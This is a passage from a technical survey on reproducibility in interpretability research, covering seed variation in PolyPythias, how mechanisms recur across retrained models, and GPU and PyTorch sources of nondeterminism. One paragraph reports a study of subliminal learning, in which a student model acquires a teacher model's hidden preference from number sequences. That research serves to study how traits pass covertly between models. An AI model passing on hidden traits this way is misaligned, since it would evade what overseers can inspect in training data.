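| Llama-2 reruns (2024) | 7 billion parameters | 10 | Checkpoints not public |
| PolyPythias (2025) | Five sizes, 14 to 410 million parameters | 10 per size | No larger models |

PolyPythias extends Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI with public weights and training data. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers varied more. On two sets of science questions, agreement between a model and its seed-0 counterpart, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5 at the end of training. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, improved along similar curves in every model size, mostly between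 steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 143,000.

Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. There were ten runs at that size, so a researcher who picked one of them at random would have had a one in five chance of studying a failed run.

Other internal measurements look stable across seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained each of its models from three seeds and measured how similar each layer's activations were to every other layer's. The pattern was almost the same for all three seeds. However, these models began with layers already trained on formal derivations, so they may have had more in common than models trained from scratch.

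### Separating initial weights from data order

Each ordinary PolyPythias seed sets both the initial weights and how the training data is arranged. The software shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so changing the seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order.

To separate the effects of data order and initial weights, EleutherAI also released six models with 160 million parameters each. According to its *PolyPythias* page, three "data-seed" models differ from the original only in data order, and three "weight-seed" models differ only in initial weights.

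*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these variants to study how different kinds of training text contribute to learning. The broad pattern over training persisted when either the initial weights or the data order changed, though changing the data order may have caused somewhat more variation.

The number in a model's label may not be the seed itself. The original model is labeled "seed 0" on the collection's page, but EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* page gives the original model's seed as 1234.

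Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used the data-seed models and added two models that share data order but not initial weights. They studied subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a preference, such as a favourite animal, from number sequences written by a "teacher" model with that preference. They counted the students whose preference was stronger than that of every control student. Among these, the median increase in the animal's probability was:

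| What teacher and student shared | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 1.9 |
| Neither | 0.8 |

In Pythia, shared initial weights seem to matter more for this kind of transfer than shared data order. This may not hold for other models. In OLMo, another open model family, the median was 2.1 points when models shared initial weights but not training text, and 3.4 points when they shared training text but not initial weights.

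### Which mechanisms return after retraining

To compare mechanisms across retrained models, researchers first have to decide which components correspond. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 9.9 in a second GPT-2 small has no special connection to head 9.9 in the first. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways components of two models can correspond. They may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, form at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight or activation space.

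Trott used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes to test the depth and timing of "1-back" heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Trott measured the average share of attention each head gave to the preceding token and followed the highest score in each model, so there was no need to match individual heads.

The highest score began to climb at around step 1,000 in all four model sizes. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The depth at which the heads formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed.

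The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The shared starting point still supports the general claim that these heads form early in training, but a claim about a particular layer would fail for some seeds. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models' predictions depend on them.

In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) tested that dependence by removing components. Kim trained several designs in which one stream of computation, the "state", stores context and another predicts the next token. In the Sequential design, every prediction layer reads the final state layer. In Two-tower, each prediction layer reads the state layer at the same depth. SPS, an earlier design, uses the same weights for both streams.

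Kim trained each main design from two seeds and counted the size of an effect as replicated if both seeds gave the same sign and the larger value was at most 1.5 times the smaller. The table gives examples of the three possible outcomes. The numbers are increases in loss (the model's average prediction error) after the removal. For the heads, they cover only tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text.

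| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove three previous-token heads, Sequential | 0.150 | 0.124 | Sign and size |
| Remove three previous-token heads, SPS | 0.076 | 0.165 | Sign only |
| Remove the top state layer, Sequential | 2.26 | 0.56 | Sign only |
| Do these heads matter more than random heads? Two-tower | Not significant | Significant | No |

The two Sequential models performed almost identically, with losses of 2.702 and 2.701, yet removing the same layer raised the loss four times as much in one as in the other. In a larger version, the increases were 0.47 and 0.11, again a ratio of about four. Similar performance is therefore poor evidence that two models rely equally on a given layer.

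Agreement in sign is weak evidence when there are only two seeds. Removing a trained layer almost always increases the loss, so both signs would probably be positive anyway. If the effect were pure noise around zero, two seeds would still agree in sign half the time. Agreement in size is more convincing, but two runs give only a rough idea of how much a third would differ.

Kim also uses the same number to set the model's seed and the shuffling of its data. The second seed was 1338 for Sequential and Two-tower but 2 for SPS and the ordinary transformer, so second-seed comparisons between these two groups also involve different data orders. Kim bases the main claims about the heads in Sequential and about the models' need for distant context on effects that replicated in size. Kim uses the sizes of layer-removal and patching effects only as evidence of direction.

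## Deterministic algorithms on a GPU

Kim's models differed because their seeds differed. Two runs with the same seed can also give different numbers, because the seed does not control the order in which a GPU adds up terms.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the computer stores it as 1250.

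If the numbers differ enough in size, the smaller one disappears completely:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any stored digit of 1e20, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first and 0.1 remains. Floating-point addition, unlike exact addition, is therefore not associative, meaning that regrouping the terms can change the sum.

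Thinking Machines also took four positive numbers and their negatives and added them up in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the computer produced 102 different answers, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. The test used Python's standard 64-bit numbers. Language models usually run in 32 or 16 bits, where rounding errors are much larger.

A GPU has many cores that work in parallel. Suppose 100 of them each hold one term of a sum. With an *atomic add*, each core adds its term to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware guarantees that every term is added, but the order depends on when each core finishes, which can change from run to run.

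A fixed-order reduction gives the same sum no matter which core finishes first. To add 100 terms, for example, five cores could each add 20 in a set order, and a last step could add the five subtotals, also in a set order. CUB, NVIDIA's library of basic GPU routines, sums numbers through a fixed tree of this kind by default and offers atomic adds as a faster option.

A fixed order makes a sum repeatable, but not more accurate, because the same rounding error recurs in every run.

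### The PyTorch settings

PyTorch's main setting for deterministic computation is `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and PyTorch often has more than one kernel for the same operation. With this setting on, PyTorch uses a deterministic kernel where one exists. If an operation is known to be nondeterministic and has no deterministic alternative, PyTorch stops with an error.

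`torch.compile`, which turns Python code into custom kernels, has respected the flag since release 2.10, according to PyTorch (2026). The compiler normally times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. A different version may be fastest the next time and add the terms in a different order, so in deterministic mode the compiler skips the timing tests that could affect the results.

PyTorch uses a library called cuBLAS for most matrix multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs. The library's manual, NVIDIA's *cuBLAS*, guarantees bit-for-bit identical results in every run for a given version, on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of cores. The guarantee holds only while a single stream (a queue of GPU work) is active. With several streams, cuBLAS may assign different scratch memory from run to run and therefore use a different implementation.

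Setting the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` to `:4096:8` or `:16:8` restores the guarantee. The first value reserves eight buffers of 4,096 KiB, or 32 MiB in total. PyTorch's default is about 8 MiB, which is consistent with NVIDIA's estimate that the setting uses roughly 24 MiB of extra memory. The second value needs less memory but may slow the program down. An older version of PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* included a warning that some operations would raise an error if the variable was missing. The current version no longer has this warning, but the variable is still worth setting because it rules out one cause of nondeterminism and uses little memory.

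Convolutions, which are common in image models, have two separate settings because they run on another NVIDIA library, cuDNN. When a program calls a convolution with a new input size, cuDNN can time several algorithms and use the fastest for the rest of the process. Timings are noisy, so the next process may use a different algorithm. Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` turns off this timing step. The algorithm that cuDNN then uses may still be nondeterministic, which `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic = True` prevents. `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` also prevents this, so a script that calls it needs only the benchmark setting in addition.

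Uninitialised memory is a less obvious cause of differences between runs. `torch.empty` reserves space for a list of numbers without setting their values, so the list contains whatever an earlier computation left there. A script that reads those values by mistake will give different results in different runs. When the main flag is on, PyTorch fills such memory with a known value, which makes the bug repeatable but doesn't fix it. Filling the memory takes time, so researchers who are sure their code never reads uninitialised values can turn this off through `torch.utils.deterministic.fill_uninitialized_memory`.

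The flag also does not cover scripts that write several different values to one memory location, for example by editing a tensor whose entries share storage. The last write to arrive determines the result, and PyTorch neither detects nor prevents this.

### Which operations the flag covers

The list of affected operations changes between releases, and old error examples remain in the documentation. PyTorch's general page on reproducibility, dated May 2026, shows `index_add_`, which adds vectors to chosen rows of a matrix, failing with an error when the flag is set. But the flag's current reference page, *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, lists the operation as deterministic. A researcher who relied on the example might rewrite working code unnecessarily.

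Cumulative sums have a similar history. In the forum thread *Deterministic problem for torch.multinomial on different device*, a user of PyTorch 2.5 got an error for `cumsum`, while another with a test build of 2.8 did not. The release 2.13 documentation for *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* still listed `cumsum` among the operations that fail, but the newest version lists it among those that work.

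Upgrading PyTorch can also make an operation non-deterministic. *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11* reports that some models stopped giving repeatable results after an upgrade from 2.8 to 2.12. The user who reported the problem traced it to a new, faster kernel for the gradient of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. A PyTorch developer replied that operations may gain or lose determinism at any time unless the flag is on. An experiment that repeats exactly without the flag may therefore stop doing so after an upgrade.

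The table shows the current status of some operations that interpretability code is likely to use on a GPU.

| Operation | Possible use | With the flag on |
|---|---|---|
| `index_add`, `scatter_add` | Adding up contributions to each SAE feature | Deterministic |
| Gradients of `gather` and `index_select` | Training on selected tokens or features | Deterministic |
| `cumsum` on fractions | Sampling text from a model | Deterministic |
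| Gradient of `Embedding` | Fine-tuning a model | Deterministic |
| `bincount` with weights | Total activation per feature | Error |
| `histc` | Histogram of activations | Error |
| `median` with positions | Finding the typical example | Error |

Most of the operations that still fail here are used in the analysis after a measurement. Moving the numbers to the CPU for that step usually avoids the error. The quickest way to check any other operation is to call it with the flag on in the installed version of PyTorch.

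### Attention backends

The forward pass computes a model's output from its input, and the backward pass works back from the output to compute gradients. In a language model, the two passes differ most in repeatability when computing attention.

PyTorch's standard attention function chooses between four implementations, called backends, while the program runs. PyTorch describes them as follows.

| Backend | Forward pass | Backward pass by default | With the flag on |
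|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Deterministic | Deterministic | Deterministic |
| Flash | Deterministic | Nondeterministic | Switches to a deterministic backward pass |
| Efficient | Deterministic | Nondeterministic | Stops splitting the work across keys, which makes it deterministic |
| cuDNN | Deterministic | Nondeterministic | PyTorch stops using this backend |

The reason is how the fast backends divide the work. Each token has a query, a key and a value, and attention compares a token's query with other tokens' keys to decide how much of each value to take in. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that FlashAttention distributes the keys and values over the cores. In the backward pass, each core can finish the gradients for its own keys and values without the other cores. But a query's gradient needs a contribution from every key, and so from many cores, which by default combine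 these contributions with atomic adds.

The flag's `warn_only=True` option replaces errors with warnings, so an unsupported operation no longer stops the script. For attention, however, the option also prevents the switch to deterministic code. The three fast backends print one warning and then run their usual nondeterministic backward pass. A researcher who misses the warning may assume that the run was deterministic.

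Setting `warn_only=True` can be safe for attention if the script also chooses the backend. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* describes a training toolkit that uses this setting but forces the math backend. Other operations, such as the gradient of bilinear interpolation, can still vary, so NVIDIA does not promise bitwise identical results for every model.

Turning the flag on can also change the forward pass. If PyTorch had been using the cuDNN backend, it switches to another one, even for code that computes no gradients. The backends add in different orders, so the activations may shift slightly. Both runs in a comparison should therefore have the same flag setting. Upgrading PyTorch can also change the backend. Before release 2.14, PyTorch used the math backend for inputs without a separate batch dimension, and PyTorch (2026) announced that these inputs now go to the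 fast backends. A script that passed such inputs may have had a deterministic backward pass by accident and lost it in September 2026. Naming the backend with PyTorch's `sdpa_kernel` prevents PyTorch from switching backends in either case.

### Forward-only and gradient-based measurements

Whether an interpretability measurement repeats exactly depends largely on whether it sends gradients through the model's attention layers.

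| Measurement | Gradients pass through | Main place where runs can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Nothing | Normally none |
| Steering vector from average activations | Nothing | Normally none |
| Probe on stored activations | The probe | Normally none |
| Attribution patching | The model, once per prompt | Attention |
| Standard SAE training | The SAE, over many steps | Custom sparse kernels |
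| Steering vector or circuit mask trained by gradient descent | The model, over many steps | Attention, with differences that build up |

Activation patching needs only forward passes. According to Thinking Machines, a language model's forward pass normally contains no atomic adds, because there are usually enough separate sums to give each core its own. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. Qiang and colleagues add that forward attention and normalisation typically compute each sum within one block of threads, in a fixed order. The one exception they identify is matrix multiplication that splits a single sum across blocks, which GPUs do mainly when the matrices are small. Patching a few short prompts may well involve small matrices, but the cuBLAS guarantee covers these multiplications as long as only one stream is active.

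A researcher who patches head 9.9 twice with the same prompts should get the same effect to the last bit. This holds only if the batches have the same number of prompts and tokens in both runs.

The patching code can also introduce nondeterminism. Overwriting activations at a list of positions uses `index_put_`, which PyTorch classes as normally nondeterministic. The order of the writes should matter only if the list contains the same position twice with different values, which is easy to do by mistake when one word fills two roles in a prompt template. PyTorch's deterministic-algorithms flag makes the result repeatable but doesn't fix the duplicate position.

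Attribution patching adds a backward pass, and how much of it goes through attention depends on the layer. In GPT-2 small, the gradient for a head in layer 11, the last layer, doesn't pass through any attention on its way from the logits, so it should be the same in every run. The gradient for head 9.9 passes back through the attention in layers 11 and 10, so the head's attribution patching score can differ between runs even though its activation patching score does not. The difference should usually be tiny, since each prompt needs only one backward pass, and averaging over prompts shrinks it further.

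Numerical differences between runs can grow from one step to the next when a researcher trains an intervention, for example by repeatedly adjusting a steering vector until the model behaves as desired. They matter less for a steering vector made by subtracting average activations, because it isn't trained in steps.

Training a standard SAE takes many steps, but it is less exposed to GPU nondeterminism than that suggests, because the language model only supplies activations and the gradients stay inside the SAE, which has no attention layers. Training the end-to-end SAEs that Braun and colleagues studied is more exposed, because it depends on the model's later layers and sends gradients back through them.

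Sparse kernels are the main risk for standard SAEs. Only a few features are active on each token, so specialised kernels save time by skipping the zeros. During training, such a kernel has to add up a feature's gradient contributions from every token on which the feature was active, and those tokens may be processed on different cores. The programmer can combine the contributions with atomic adds or sort them into a fixed order first. PyTorch's flag cannot change this choice because it affects only PyTorch's own operations. NVIDIA had the same problem with a custom attention kernel whose backward pass used atomic adds, and added a separate setting that replaces the kernel with ordinary PyTorch code.

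Researchers can search a kernel's source code for atomic adds, but not every atomic add makes results vary between runs. *Speeding up JumpReLU SAE inference with custom Triton* presents a kernel that uses one to count the active features on each token. These counts are whole numbers small enough to add up exactly in any order, so this atomic add is harmless, unlike one that adds up gradients. Stevens's SAE is written in plain PyTorch, so it has no custom kernel to check. It finds the strongest activations, builds a mask of zeros and ones, and multiplies by the mask, which wastes some arithmetic on zeros.

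### Checking two runs bit by bit

Settings can fail silently, so a researcher should test whether they worked. The first step is to set the controls, in addition to the seeds:

```
# in the shell, before Python starts
export CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8

# at the top of the script
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False
```

The researcher then runs the script twice, each time in a new process, and saves the outputs to disk. Repeating the measurement inside one process is a weaker test because cuDNN keeps its choice of algorithm until the process ends. A second pass would reuse that choice and hide a difference that would appear in a later run. The random number generators would also continue from where the first pass left them.

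The comparison between runs has to cover every bit. PyTorch prints only a few decimals by default, and `torch.allclose` accepts small differences. `torch.equal` is stricter, but it treats 0 and −0 as equal, and it reports a mismatch even when both runs contain NaN (an undefined result) in the same position. Reading the stored bits as integers avoids both problems. For 32-bit numbers the test is `torch.equal(a.view(torch.int32), b.view(torch.int32))`, and for 16-bit numbers `int16` replaces `int32`.

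If the outputs differ, the next step is to find where the difference first appears. Suppose two runs of attribution patching on GPT-2 small give different scores for head 9.9. The researcher saves the logits and every head's activations and gradients from both runs, then compares them. The activations and logits match, so the forward pass repeated exactly. The researcher then checks the gradients from layer 11 down, because the backward pass starts at the output. The gradients match at layer 11's heads but differ at layer 10's. The backward pass through layer 11's attention lies between these two points, and a forgotten `warn_only=True` would explain the difference.

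For a deep model, the researcher can compare the middle layer first and then keep halving the remaining range, which takes at most four comparisons for 12 layers. Rounding occasionally makes the runs match again in a later layer, so comparing every layer is safer if the files fit on disk. PyTorch's DebugMode, extended in release 2.10, can narrow the search to a single operation. It records a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for each operation's inputs and outputs, and the first hash that differs between the runs usually points to the cause.

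Two matching runs are some evidence that a script is deterministic, but not proof, because cores may happen to finish in the same order both times. If a nondeterministic script matched the first run bit for bit half the time, one repeat would fail to reveal the problem half the time, and ten independent repeats would all fail to reveal it about once in a thousand.

### What determinism costs

The largest measured slowdowns are in the attention backward pass. On NVIDIA H800 GPUs, Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3 lowered throughput by up to 37.9%, so the same work took up to 1.6 times as long. This happens because the cores have to add their contributions in turn, and many sit idle while they wait. The figure is the worst case in their tests and covers only one part of training, so a full training run would slow down less.

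Much of this loss comes from poor scheduling. Qiang and colleagues changed the order in which the cores process their shares of the work so that fewer of them wait at once, which made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) removes the waiting. Each core rounds its contributions to multiples of a step size chosen in advance, so they can be added as integers, whose sum is the same in any order. On an H100 GPU, this deterministic backward pass was up to 1.84 times as fast as the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and its successor, and 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic kernel.

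PyTorch made a similar change in release 2.13 to FlexAttention, its tool for writing custom attention patterns. When the flag is on, FlexAttention uses a precomputed write order instead of atomic adds. PyTorch (2026) calls this "effectively free" and reports an overhead of 0.2% at 32,768 tokens, but that figure is for the function that prepares the attention mask, not for the slowdown in the backward pass.

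The math backend is slower than the others and uses more memory, because it stores a score for every pair of tokens. For GPT-2 small, with 12 heads and 1,024 tokens, these scores, stored as 32-bit numbers, take 48 MiB per layer for each prompt. The memory grows with the square of the length, so a model with the same number of heads would need 48 GiB per layer at 32,768 tokens. For long texts, the deterministic version of the Flash or Efficient backend is more practical.

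Few interpretability measurements incur the full slowdown. Activation patching has no backward pass to slow down, and attribution patching has one per prompt. For longer jobs, a script can turn the flag on for the backward pass alone, as the PyTorch developer who answered the question about embeddings pointed out. Researchers can also use deterministic mode only while they develop and test their code. If a rewritten patching script returns the same bits as the old one on the same prompts, the rewrite has not changed the measurement on those prompts. Without determinism, the researcher would have to judge whether a difference in the fifth decimal came from rounding or a bug.

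## Same seed, different batch, precision or GPU

Deterministic mode reproduces a result exactly only if the batches, the number format and the GPU stay the same. A colleague who patches head 9.9 with the same seed and prompts but a different batch size may get a slightly different number.

### Batch invariance

A kernel is batch-invariant if an input's result does not depend on what the GPU processes alongside it. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) require the output to be bitwise identical regardless of the batch's size, the other inputs in the batch and the input's position in it.

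In an example from Thinking Machines, a GPU multiplies one row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect that row's result, but the two results differed by up to 1,669.25. Running the script again gives the same difference, because each multiplication is deterministic on its own. The difference is so large because the example adds products as large as a million that mostly cancel, which magnifies rounding errors.

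The results differ because GPU software picks a method to suit the shape of the input. With many rows, each core can compute complete sums for its own part of the output. With one row, there may be too few sums to occupy all the cores, so the software may split each sum into parts, which changes the order of addition. Bao and colleagues show an attention kernel, written by an AI agent, that divides a target number of work blocks by eight times the batch size to decide how many parts to use, so a larger batch means fewer, longer parts. They confirmed that 19 of 83 published AI-written kernels that process batches of independent inputs were not batch-invariant. Such kernels can pass ordinary correctness tests, which tolerate small differences.

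### A thousand completions of one prompt

At temperature 0, a language model always outputs its most probable token, so generating text involves no random draws. In September 2025, Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

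All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", so most of the 80 versions diverged after that point. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical throughout.

A server groups waiting requests into batches, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size changes the rounding, and if two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different text. The same can happen to language models that explain features or judge explanations when they run on a shared server.

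### Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention

Only operations that add numbers together can break batch invariance in this way. In a language model's forward pass, these are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalisation rescales each token's activations, which requires a sum over that token's values. Thinking Machines gives each token to a single core. If there are more tokens than cores, each core handles several in turn. If there are fewer, some cores stay idle, whereas an ordinary kernel might split each sum across cores to keep them all busy. The slowdown is usually tolerable because small batches finish quickly.

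A matrix multiplication kernel divides the output into tiles and assigns each to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy a large GPU, so an ordinary library may split each sum among several cores. It may also switch to a different hardware instruction for a small batch, which can change the order of addition. Thinking Machines uses one kernel configuration for all shapes, which made multiplication about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's cuBLAS.

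Attention is harder to make reproducible because its sums run over the tokens of the text. When a model generates text, it processes one new token at a time and compares it with the stored keys of all earlier tokens. A long text then requires a few very long sums, and computing each one whole would leave most of the GPU idle. Attention code usually splits each sum into parts, with the number of parts depending on how many cores are free. A 1,000-key sum might be split into four parts of 250 keys or eight parts of 125, so the subtotals change with the load.

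Thinking Machines instead fixes the size of each part. With a size of 256, the 1,000 keys always form three parts of 256 and one of 232. The server can spread these parts over any number of cores without changing the subtotals.

The boundaries also have to stay in place when a server processes a long text in chunks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives an example with two texts of 6,000 tokens each, chunks of up to 8,192 tokens and a part size of 2,048. The first text leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second. A server that filled the chunk would cut the second text 144 tokens into its second part, and where it cut would depend on the length of the unrelated first text. SGLang cuts the text at a multiple of 2,048 tokens and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

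### Cost and current support

Thinking Machines built its demonstration on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Generating 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the default kernels. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. LMSYS reported the same month that SGLang, another open-source server, had an average slowdown of 34% with two of its attention backends.

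The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that requires determinism forces its whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. LLM-42 instead generates text with fast kernels, then checks it by repeating the computation at a fixed batch shape. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape, so it can keep most of the fast kernels.

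Researchers can do something similar by hand. If they split 500 prompts into batches of 16, the last batch has only 4, and they can fill it with 12 dummy prompts. Every batch then has the same shape, if all prompts are also padded to the same length.

In vLLM, the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` turns on batch invariance. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs of compute capability 8.0 or higher and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The tested models include small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models but not GPT-2. The corresponding option in SGLang is `--enable-deterministic-inference`. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a seed for each request makes random sampling repeatable too, and the default seed is 42. SGLang also supplies a test that counts the distinct outputs for the same prompt; the count should be 1.

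These settings do not affect interpretability code that reads activations directly in PyTorch. Thinking Machines has published a library of its kernels that can replace PyTorch's, but Bao and colleagues point out that it covers only four operators.

### Splitting a model across GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every weight matrix. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain why batch-invariant kernels are not enough in this case. In some layers, each GPU computes complete sums for its share of the outputs, so the number of GPUs makes no difference. In other layers, each sum is split across all the GPUs, which then combine their subtotals. Using four GPUs instead of two means combining four subtotals instead of two, which changes the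 order of addition.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models with fixed sampling seeds on competition mathematics problems, using up to 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size. For Qwen3-8B on one set of problems, they counted the distinct outputs per problem across the 12 combinations:

| Kernels | Average number of distinct outputs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.00 |
| Batch-invariant | 7.87 |
| Batch-invariant, with additions in a fixed tree | 1 |

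The fixed tree adds neighbouring partial results in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, until one total remains. If there are eight partial results, one GPU can compute the whole tree, or two GPUs can each compute half and add the two halves at the end. The additions are the same either way. On four GPUs, inference with the fixed tree took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary inference.

vLLM now adds the GPUs' subtotals in a fixed order. This makes results independent of batch size for a given number of GPUs, but it does not make a run on two GPUs match a run on four. Researchers can avoid the problem by placing whole layers on different GPUs, because Zhang and colleagues note that this leaves every sum intact.

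### Bfloat16, float16 and float32

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. Each extra mantissa bit therefore halves the gap between neighbouring numbers.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap just above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
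| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders. In bfloat16, adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number bfloat16 can represent, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. In float32, both orders give the same result, about 1.0043.

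Real activations follow the same arithmetic. When Khatri changed only the batch size, activations moved about eight times as far in bfloat16 as in float16, which matches float16's three extra mantissa bits (2³ = 8). In float32, for two of the three models, at least 99.9% of the activation vectors at the end of the prompt stayed bitwise identical.

All runs of the third model, Gemma-3-4B, used the same type of GPU, so the effects of batch size and precision can be compared directly. Changing the batch size within bfloat16 changed the model's activations by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% from switching between float32 and bfloat16. A report that states the precision but not the batch size therefore omits a setting with at least as large an effect, though this result comes from only one model.

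Float16 has more mantissa bits than bfloat16 but a much smaller range. Gemma's activations exceeded that range, and 80% of the Gemma tensors Khatri stored in float16 contained undefined values. A researcher who switches from bfloat16 to float16 for better repeatability should first check that the model's activations fit within float16's range.

### Twelve configurations of the same evaluation

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect benchmark results. They ran four models at temperature 0 on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32, which makes 12 configurations. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

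| Problems and format | DeepSeek (Qwen 7B) | DeepSeek (Llama 8B) | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, bfloat16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24, float16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24, float32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, bfloat16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, float16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, float32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a small difference has many chances to change the text. The 9.15-point variation is also partly due to the size of the test, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems and each answer is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, even though its text differed between configurations on more than 90% of them. In float32, the text differed on 2.2% of the problems.

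Variation tended to be larger with four GPUs than with two, and with small batches than with large ones. Yuan and colleagues recommend float32 when reporting a single run at temperature 0, and otherwise several runs with random sampling, reported with error bars. Their method, LayerCast, stores weights in bfloat16 but computes in float32. It uses 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of examples diverged.

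### The structure of rounding noise

Rounding changed the top choice less often in a test on random matrices than it would have if the errors were independent random noise, which is a simple assumption for predicting how often a model's top choice will change. In *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, Yashwanth (November 2025) multiplied an input alone and then as part of a batch of 16, and repeated this 10,000 times. The largest of the 1,024 outputs never changed, whereas independent, normally distributed noise of the measured size should have changed it in 1.36% of trials in bfloat16 and 0.17% in float16.

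Yashwanth concludes that the errors are correlated, so the leading outputs move together and keep their order. The evidence is that the off-diagonal entries of the noise's covariance matrix, which link different outputs, account for 9% of the matrix's summed absolute values in bfloat16 and 47% in float16. However, this share is a poor test of correlation, because chance correlations in a finite sample can't cancel when the absolute values of about a million entries are added up. With 10,000 trials, even independent normal noise would give a share of about 89%.

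A simpler explanation for the missing changes is that a 16-bit output can change only in whole steps. The average noise was so small that most outputs probably stayed the same while a few changed by one step. A normal distribution describes such errors badly, whether or not they are correlated.

Activations in real language models give better evidence that rounding noise has structure. Khatri found that the noise tended to be larger along directions in which the activations varied more. It did not push activations steadily in one direction as the batch grew. Activations from batches of 4 and 16 differed about as much as those from batches of 4 and 8, as they would if each batch size produced a fresh draw of noise. The noise also changed which activations were closest to each other. In bfloat16, the Jaccard index between an activation's ten nearest neighbours in two runs was about 0.95, so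 roughly 3% of the neighbours were different. Methods that cluster activations or look up neighbours may therefore be less repeatable than methods that use broad directions.

### The gap between the top two tokens

GPU models differ in rounding as well as in the order of addition. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that NVIDIA's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, round differently from one generation to the next, and that NVIDIA does not document how. Software can also use tensor cores for multiplication that is nominally float32, using a format called TF32 that keeps only 10 mantissa bits of each input.

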